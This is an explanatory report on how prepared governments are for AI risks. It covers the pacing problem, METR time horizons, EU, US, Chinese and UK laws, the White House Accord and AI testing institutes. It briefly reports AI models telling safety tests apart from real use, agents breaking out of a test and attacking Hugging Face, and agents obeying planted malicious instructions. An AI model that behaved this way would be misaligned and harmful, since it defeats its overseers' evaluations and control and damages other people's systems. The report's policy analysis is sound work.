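# Government preparedness for AI risks, and how national leaders discuss those risks with each other

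## What does it mean for a government to be prepared for AI risks?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence through misuse, malfunction, or damaging changes to society as the technology spreads. A government is prepared for AI risk to the degree that it can notice such a harm, judge how serious it is, act on it by law, respond to an emergency, and coordinate with other states. Governments first took up the subject together at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Since then, AI models have become far more capable, and heads of state and government have begun to raise the subject in one-on-one meetings. People disagree about whether preparedness has kept up with the technology, partly because "prepared" covers several abilities, and a government can have some without the others.

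### Frontier models and their risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write text and software, interpret images and operate a computer, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Developers train frontier models on very large amounts of data and then refine them for particular kinds of work. They call a model an agent when it carries out long chains of actions with little human supervision.

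Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit and drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Few developers can afford this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build frontier models in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Because these are private companies, officials depend on them for much of what they know about the models.

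Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes developing biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. Malfunctions include a model distinguishing safety tests from real use, which has become more common and could let a dangerous ability go undetected in testing. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from wide use of AI. Early data showed no effect of AI on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

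The most serious malfunction is loss of control. In the wider sense, this means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement may not hold for the models of late 2026.

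### Five functions of preparedness

A government notices a risk when word of it reaches an official who can do something about it. Many governments would claim this ability, and the claim is fairly easy to check. The best evidence is the date the company learned of each incident and the date the government did. A reporting duty helps if companies comply with it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Signing is only a promise, so better evidence that the government can notice risks would be reports that arrive before the newspapers have the story.

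A government needs technical staff to judge AI risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what it will do, or what harm it can cause, in the world. A ministry that relies only on the developer's test results has this problem too, and the developer also has an interest in interpreting those results favourably. Several countries have set up AI security institutes, government bodies that test frontier models and advise ministers. If an institute ran its own tests before release, with enough access to the model to look for dangerous abilities, that would be evidence that the government can judge risks. A published finding that contradicts the developer would be stronger evidence, because it shows that the institute reached its own view.

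Legal power to act means that a named official can compel a company to hand over information, or to fix, delay or withdraw a model. The evidence for this power is a statute that is in force (many pass years before they take effect), covers the case at hand, and carries a penalty large enough to matter to the company. Voluntary commitments do not count, however detailed, because the company that wrote them can rewrite them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their frontier models, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

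Governments rely on emergency response when their other functions have failed. Bengio and colleagues group the relevant measures by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt afterwards. A hospital network might resist an AI-enabled cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It could absorb an attack by cutting off infected machines while backup systems keep the wards running, and recover by restoring its records from offline copies. Afterwards, incident reports to a qualified body would help other hospitals to adapt. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well any of these measures work against AI risks in particular. That is a reason to give more credit to a government that has rehearsed its plan and published what went wrong than to one that has only written a plan. The plan should also state who makes decisions when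 an emergency happens outside working hours.

Coordination with other states matters because a company in one country can serve users in all of them. It matters even more for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies. The weakest evidence of coordination is a joint declaration. An agreed definition of an incident is stronger evidence, and a contact point with named staff on both ends is stronger still. The strongest is a record that one government used the contact point and the other answered in time to help.

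The functions depend on one another, and a government's strength in one can go unused because it lacks another. A regulator with the power to halt a model will not use it on a danger it doesn't know about. Even if a capable testing institute finds the danger, there may be no one with the legal authority to act on its findings.

### Two meanings of lag

When people say that governments lag behind AI, they can mean delay or incomplete coverage. Delay is the time between when a risk appears and when a government is ready for it. Coverage is the range of risks for which the government is ready at all, and it is incomplete when some risks fall under no law, official or plan. A government can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

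In Arden, an invented country, a faked video of a candidate disrupts an election in January. By May, very quickly for a legislature, parliament has passed a law requiring labels on AI-generated video, and the law is in force. In August an AI agent that a local firm is testing gets into the computers of a regional hospital. The firm has no duty to report it, so the health ministry learns of it from a journalist nine days later. No official has the power to order the firm to switch the agent off, and the emergency centre has no contact at the firm. Arden is a model for other countries if preparedness is measured by delay on the risk it chose to address, but its coverage was too narrow to prepare it for the more dangerous event. Its neighbour, Brack, spent three years on a single law that covers incident reporting, testing and emergency orders. Brack was worse off than Arden in every respect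 during those years, but was then better prepared for an emergency like the one at the hospital.

Measuring either delay or coverage requires judgement. Delay depends on when a risk is considered to have first appeared, which could be in a laboratory paper, a company's private test or a public disaster, years apart. Measuring coverage requires a list of risks, and every government will fall short if that list includes every hazard anyone has imagined. The distinction still matters for choosing remedies, because faster procedures shorten delay but do nothing about a risk that no one has put before parliament.

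### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Concern that law changes too slowly predates frontier AI models. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected the arguments about what they called the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In his chapter, law professor Gary Marchant argued both that computing, gene sequencing and other fields were improving exponentially and that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower over the same decades.

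One of his examples concerns air pollution. The US Congress tied its clean-air requirements to an ozone standard without allowing for changes in that standard, even though it directed the Environmental Protection Agency in the same statute to update the standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd. The case shows how a law's coverage can shrink without any change to its text, because legislators describe a technology as it is when they vote and the technology then changes.

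In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland argues that law should keep pace with a technology rather than wait until somebody is about to sell it. Lawmakers who have followed it from the start will understand it sooner. Waiting also risks what he calls "lock in". Once other systems and businesses depend on a technology, changing it becomes difficult or impossible, even if a better design was available earlier.

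That second reason leads to an older and harder problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in a 1980 book on the social control of technology. Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, a society could control a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later, in Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the early ignorance to the fact that the technology is still changing and its effects show only after people have built it into products and used it at scale.

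People often cite the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma together, but they call for different remedies. A faster parliament would ease the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because even a parliament that could legislate in a week would be doing so without knowing the technology's effects. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

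Collingridge advised societies to respond to the dilemma by keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions they can later correct, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers quote the dilemma and neglect most of this advice. Some of Marchant's proposals are similar, such as compulsory reviews at fixed intervals and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. If correctable decisions are preferable, releasing an open-weight model deserves more caution than most decisions about AI, because nobody can reverse the release.

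### Time horizons

Judging how far behind a government is requires a measure of how fast AI models are improving. A common one is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

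*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Researchers first timed human experts on a set of tasks. They then gave the same tasks to each model, about eight times each, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, if a task takes a human the time *t*, the model's 50% horizon is *h*, and *b* is a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

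P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and would be a quarter as long if *b* were 1.

The 2025 paper estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a correction that March lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates are close to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave "roughly every four months". These are hardly independent confirmations, since the institute used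 METR's own measure.

A major law can easily take two years. In that time, the horizon will grow 64-fold if it keeps doubling every four months, but only about elevenfold if it doubles every seven. A government that plans on the slower rate will underestimate the horizon by a factor of about six if the faster one is right.

The measure's most pressing limit is that models are becoming too capable for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours" by May 2026. The original tasks ran from one second to 16 hours of human work, and when a model succeeds at nearly all of them, too few failures remain to estimate the curve reliably. Anyone who quotes a doubling time for late 2026 is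 therefore partly assuming that the earlier trend continued.

The tasks are also narrow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the original tasks came from software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. A longer horizon also does not translate directly into a larger risk. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker, who can try again, but it is useless to a surgeon.

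### How to read a readout

Evidence about what leaders say to each other is different, because almost nobody outside the room hears it. After a meeting, officials on each side publish their own summary, called a readout. They choose what to include with their own public, their allies and the other government in mind. A readout is therefore better evidence of what a government wants people to believe about a meeting than of what happened there. In a joint statement, by contrast, both sides have negotiated and accepted the wording.

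A point is fairly reliable if both governments' readouts of a meeting report it. If only one does, the other government may have forgotten the point, thought it minor, or disliked it. In a readout, "raised" means only that one leader spoke about the point, and "discussed" means that the other replied. If one readout says the leaders "agreed", the reader should check whether the other uses the word as well.

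Omissions are harder to interpret, and their weight as evidence depends on how often officials leave out topics that their leader discussed. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is an even chance that two presidents talked about AI risk. If officials omit half of the topics discussed, a readout that doesn't mention AI lowers that chance from one half to one third. If they omit only one topic in ten, it lowers the chance to about one in eleven. Most readouts of leaders' meetings are short, and officials have many reasons to leave out a sensitive subject, so an omission is usually weak evidence that nobody raised it. It is somewhat better evidence that neither government wanted to commit itself in public.

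## Do laws keep pace with the models?

The European Union, China and several US states have binding laws on frontier AI, but they moved at very different speeds. China's internet regulator took four months to go from a published draft to duties on companies, and California took a year. The EU took more than five years to go from first proposing its AI Act to being able to penalise model developers. The United Kingdom and the US federal government have no comparable law. The table shows the position at the start of December 2026.

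| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duty | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021, without rules on such models | In force August 2024 | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them, fine developers |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Inspect systems, order corrections, fine companies |
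| EU AI Omnibus (amends the AI Act) | November 2025 | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Ban systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Demand safety plans and incident reports; seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | February 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Once the state has set up its process | Validate AI auditors |
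| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Demand safety plans and incident reports; seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | 2026 | Audits from 2028 | Require independent safety audits |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | Assess services before public launch; suspend them |

### What the laws cover

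The EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI by its use. A system counts as high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose such as hiring or border control, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. The EU's two legislative bodies, the Council and the Parliament, added some during negotiations that continued after the release of ChatGPT.

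The strictest of those rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must address dangers that include cyber offence, loss of control and chemical, biological or nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must also notify the Commission while such a model is still in development, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), but the Commission is reviewing that threshold, as its page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes. A fixed number in a statute has the same weakness Marchant found in the US clean-air rules. Developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a model just below the threshold today may outperform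 an older one that was well above it.

In the United States, California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours for an incident report. It takes effect in January 2027, but developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

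Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reviews the recent wave of state laws and identifies Illinois as the state that requires safety audits. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation matters because an audit means little if the developer can hire anyone to conduct it.

China has no single AI statute. Its regulators write short, binding rules for one type of service at a time. Under the best known of these, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026, as the South China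 Morning Post reported that month in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. China's approach resembles that of Arden, the invented country whose parliament dealt quickly with one risk and left others uncovered. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops or tests without offering them to the public in mainland China. They would therefore not cover an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory's test environment, though general cybersecurity law would still apply.

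### How far models move while a law waits

The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete. The number of times it doubles between a law's adoption and its first use is the gap in months divided by the doubling time in months. The time horizon grows by a factor of two raised to that number.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and enforcement against general-purpose models began 24 months later. Doubling every four months gives 64-fold growth over that period, and doubling every seven months gives about elevenfold growth. In Illinois, about 18 months separate the governor's signature in 2026 from the first audits in 2028, which gives about 23-fold growth at the faster rate and about sixfold at the slower one. The choice of rate matters more than the exact number of months, since one month more or less changes the faster result by about a fifth.

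The growth estimate also depends on the end date. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply with the AI Act from August 2025, a year before the Commission could penalise them. Counting only to August 2025 gives three doublings at the four-month rate, so the growth is eightfold instead of 64-fold.

None of these figures measures danger. The harm a model can do depends on its access and who directs it, as well as on how long it can work unaided. A model with a 20-hour horizon and no internet connection is less of a threat to a hospital than one with a two-hour horizon that has the administrator's password. Some of the worst misuse may not require a long task, if the attacker lacks only one piece of knowledge. Developers can also improve their safeguards while horizons grow.

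The calculation also leaves out what the law requires. It gives the same 64-fold figure for a law that regulates one named product as for a law that requires developers to assess whatever serious risks their newest model poses, although the broader duty will stay relevant much longer. A requirement to guard against loss of control made as much sense in 2026 as in 2024. The calculation shows roughly how much the technology has changed since legislators last considered it, which is a good reason to re-examine an old law but not proof that the law has failed.

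### Laws that came before the harm

"Europe anticipated this development," said Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, when enforcement of the AI Act's transparency rules began, as quoted in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The dates partly support her. The EU's duties on loss of control and cyber offence applied from August 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's duty to report incidents had been in force for six months by then, so legislators in both places had recognised the hazard before the attack.

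However, the Commission's power to enforce those duties did not begin until weeks after the attack. The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that an accident during testing is outside the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers already dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases. Virkkunen has good reason to say that the EU foresaw this type of harm, but it is less clear that the law covers the circumstances in which it occurred.

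The EU has also moved quickly after a harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexual images of real people that users had made with its Grok chatbot. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that make such images to the Omnibus, which they were already considering. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Eleven months from scandal to enforceable ban is fast for any legislature, and it helped that the harm was easy to understand and had few defenders.

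The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, by 16 and 12 months. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for producing them. Standards define what vague legal terms such as "appropriate accuracy" mean in practice. Without them, a firm selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to guess how much testing was enough, and so would the official inspecting it. Companies had also lobbied for more time, which probably contributed to the delay. Still, the missing standards show that a law can be passed on schedule and take effect late because the technical work is unfinished.

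The EU avoided the same delay for general-purpose models by using a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in under a year with input from companies and civil society. The code is voluntary, but following it gives developers an accepted way to show that they meet their legal duties.

A long wait before a law takes effect also gives opponents time to change it. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and then postponed its start. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A count of the AI laws a legislature has passed can therefore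 include laws that never took effect.

### What the EU's AI Office can do to a developer

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its usual first step is a request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

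If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to meet an obligation it has neglected or to reduce a risk that an evaluation has exposed. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Before that point, the developer can offer its own commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

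The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and he argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a one-time fine. The article also describes an anonymous inbox where engineers and contractors can report their own companies to the Office.

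The Office first used its powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the Office, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is less likely to be right, because Borak's report had appeared three days earlier. One set of questions dealt with security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

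Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the leading companies had replied to the safety questions and that the Office was still analysing the answers as of 9 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's incidents. In October, Constantin had written that the Office was "investigating" the two companies, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen was more cautious, saying that information requests always come first and that investigations are possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

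In a letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three advocacy groups, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The letter implies that the Office had not publicly gone beyond its first step by late November. Four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator, but it is long enough for one full doubling at the faster rate.

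### London and Washington

The British government announced in July 2024 that it would place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Until ministers act, the UK depends on regulators that each cover one sector and on the cooperation of companies.

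The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The midterm elections of November 2026 made one more likely. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress convenes in January 2027, but the Democratic majorities will be too small to override a veto by President Trump, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

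The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 after releasing a draft in June. It would require large developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Other proposals are more drastic. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

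Much of the dispute in Washington is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, in the debate that Keith reported. Over three years, the time horizon would grow about 500-fold at the faster doubling rate and about 35-fold at the slower one.

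Technology companies reply that 50 different rulebooks would be costly, above all for small firms. Their trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. In November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Obernolte has not endorsed the change. If Trahan's version became law, California, New York and Illinois could keep updating their rules without waiting for Congress.

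### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026 the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is one page long and contains four commitments. Each company will

1. monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems,
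2. give an internal team responsibility for checking that these controls work,
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process and make sure that problems are fixed.

The Accord has no legal force, though supporters have called it "morally binding", a phrase in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, but sets no date for doing so. It also names no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves, which may breach antitrust law because they are competitors. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating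 the pace of development. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services and would gain from accreditation rules, but the question is fair, and California's new laws try to answer it.

The Accord's advantage is speed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the signatories agreed on at their 3 December 2026 meeting. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January. The first deadline falls three months after signature, which is less than one doubling even at the faster rate, whereas Illinois will take about a year and a half to reach its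 first audit.

But companies face no penalty for missing a deadline under the Accord, and they can stop paying for the audits if they find them inconvenient. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government, so officials could know that all six companies had completed their audits but not whether any of the models had failed.

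## Which government bodies can test models and respond to an emergency?

Britain, the United States, the European Union and China all have officials who test AI models. Britain's testers have published some of the most detailed results, but they have no legal power over the companies. The EU's AI Office and China's internet regulator can order a developer to cooperate, but there is less public evidence of what they can find through their own testing. Planning for an AI emergency is less advanced than testing, at least in Britain and the United States.

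| | Britain | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | AI Security Institute (AISI) | CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST | AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China, plus state-backed laboratories |
| Legal basis | Directorate of a ministry | Began under a presidential order in 2023 | EU AI Act | Generative AI measures of 2023 |
| Money | About £66 million a year, before new funds in the 2026 Budget | About $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget | Spread across several institutions |
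| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Developers notify the Commission, but need no approval to launch | Security assessment before public launch |
| Power to compel | None | None of its own | Can demand access and fine developers | Can suspend a service |
| Who receives the results | Ministers and the developer, sometimes the public | The developer and US agencies, sometimes the public | The Commission | The regulator |

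### The British and American institutes

AISI opened in November 2023 as part of the British science ministry. It has more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. It has attracted strong engineers even though it pays less than AI companies do.

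AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models, and in the autumn of 2026 it seemed to be losing some of that access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a September Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. In a letter that month, AISI confirmed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it remained unclear whether AISI could test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

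Asked about access, Narayan said, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A British law requiring access would strengthen AISI's position, but it might not be enough, because a developer under pressure from Washington could comply by launching its model later in Britain than elsewhere.

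The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but is still better known as CAISI. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for national security risks, and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

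CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading US models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The evaluation shows that CAISI can reach an unfavorable conclusion about a developer, but it is much easier for a US agency to publish one about a foreign competitor than about OpenAI or Google.

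In June 2026 President Trump ordered a wider scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, which Crowell & Moring describe as voluntary. The scheme gives officials a chance to find dangers early, but companies can decline to take part and still launch their models.

CAISI receives about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and says the government gave it £240 million in 2025. In October 2026 ministers promised AISI another £120 million, and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

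Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest $195–205 billion in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (July 2026). At that rate, about $23 million an hour, Alphabet would spend the equivalent of AISI's yearly budget in less than four hours and CAISI's in less than half an hour. Most of Alphabet's investment pays for data centres, which a testing body doesn't need on nearly the same scale. The comparison is more worrying for recruitment, because the institutes and the companies want to hire many of the same people.

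### Capacity in Brussels and Beijing

The AI Office can demand a model's source code, but it needs people who can understand it. In 2025 the European Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff. These include lawyers and officials who promote the use of AI, so far fewer could test a model for signs of loss of control. That year the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Hiring contractors is a quick way to gain expertise, but the best qualified may also work for the companies they are assessing.

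In China, officials test models before the public can use them. Developers first test their own models against a national standard, which requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that many of the officials' questions were about politically sensitive subjects. A model could pass such a test and still be able to break into a hospital's computers, because officials learn little from its answers about what it would do as an agent.

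Other Chinese institutions do test for the dangers that worry AISI. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks that included cyber offence, self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers) and help with biological weapons. It concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines", the thresholds it considered intolerable. The laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies that Beijing presents as its counterpart to the AI security institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the network's main job as representing China in international discussions.

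China has a regulator with legal power and laboratories with relevant expertise. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the laboratories' findings influence the regulator's decisions. A warning from the Shanghai laboratory would not by itself stop a launch.

### Two British tests of 2026

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can study attacks without harming anyone. The range imitated a company's network, and taking it over required 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It was the first model to complete all of them. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

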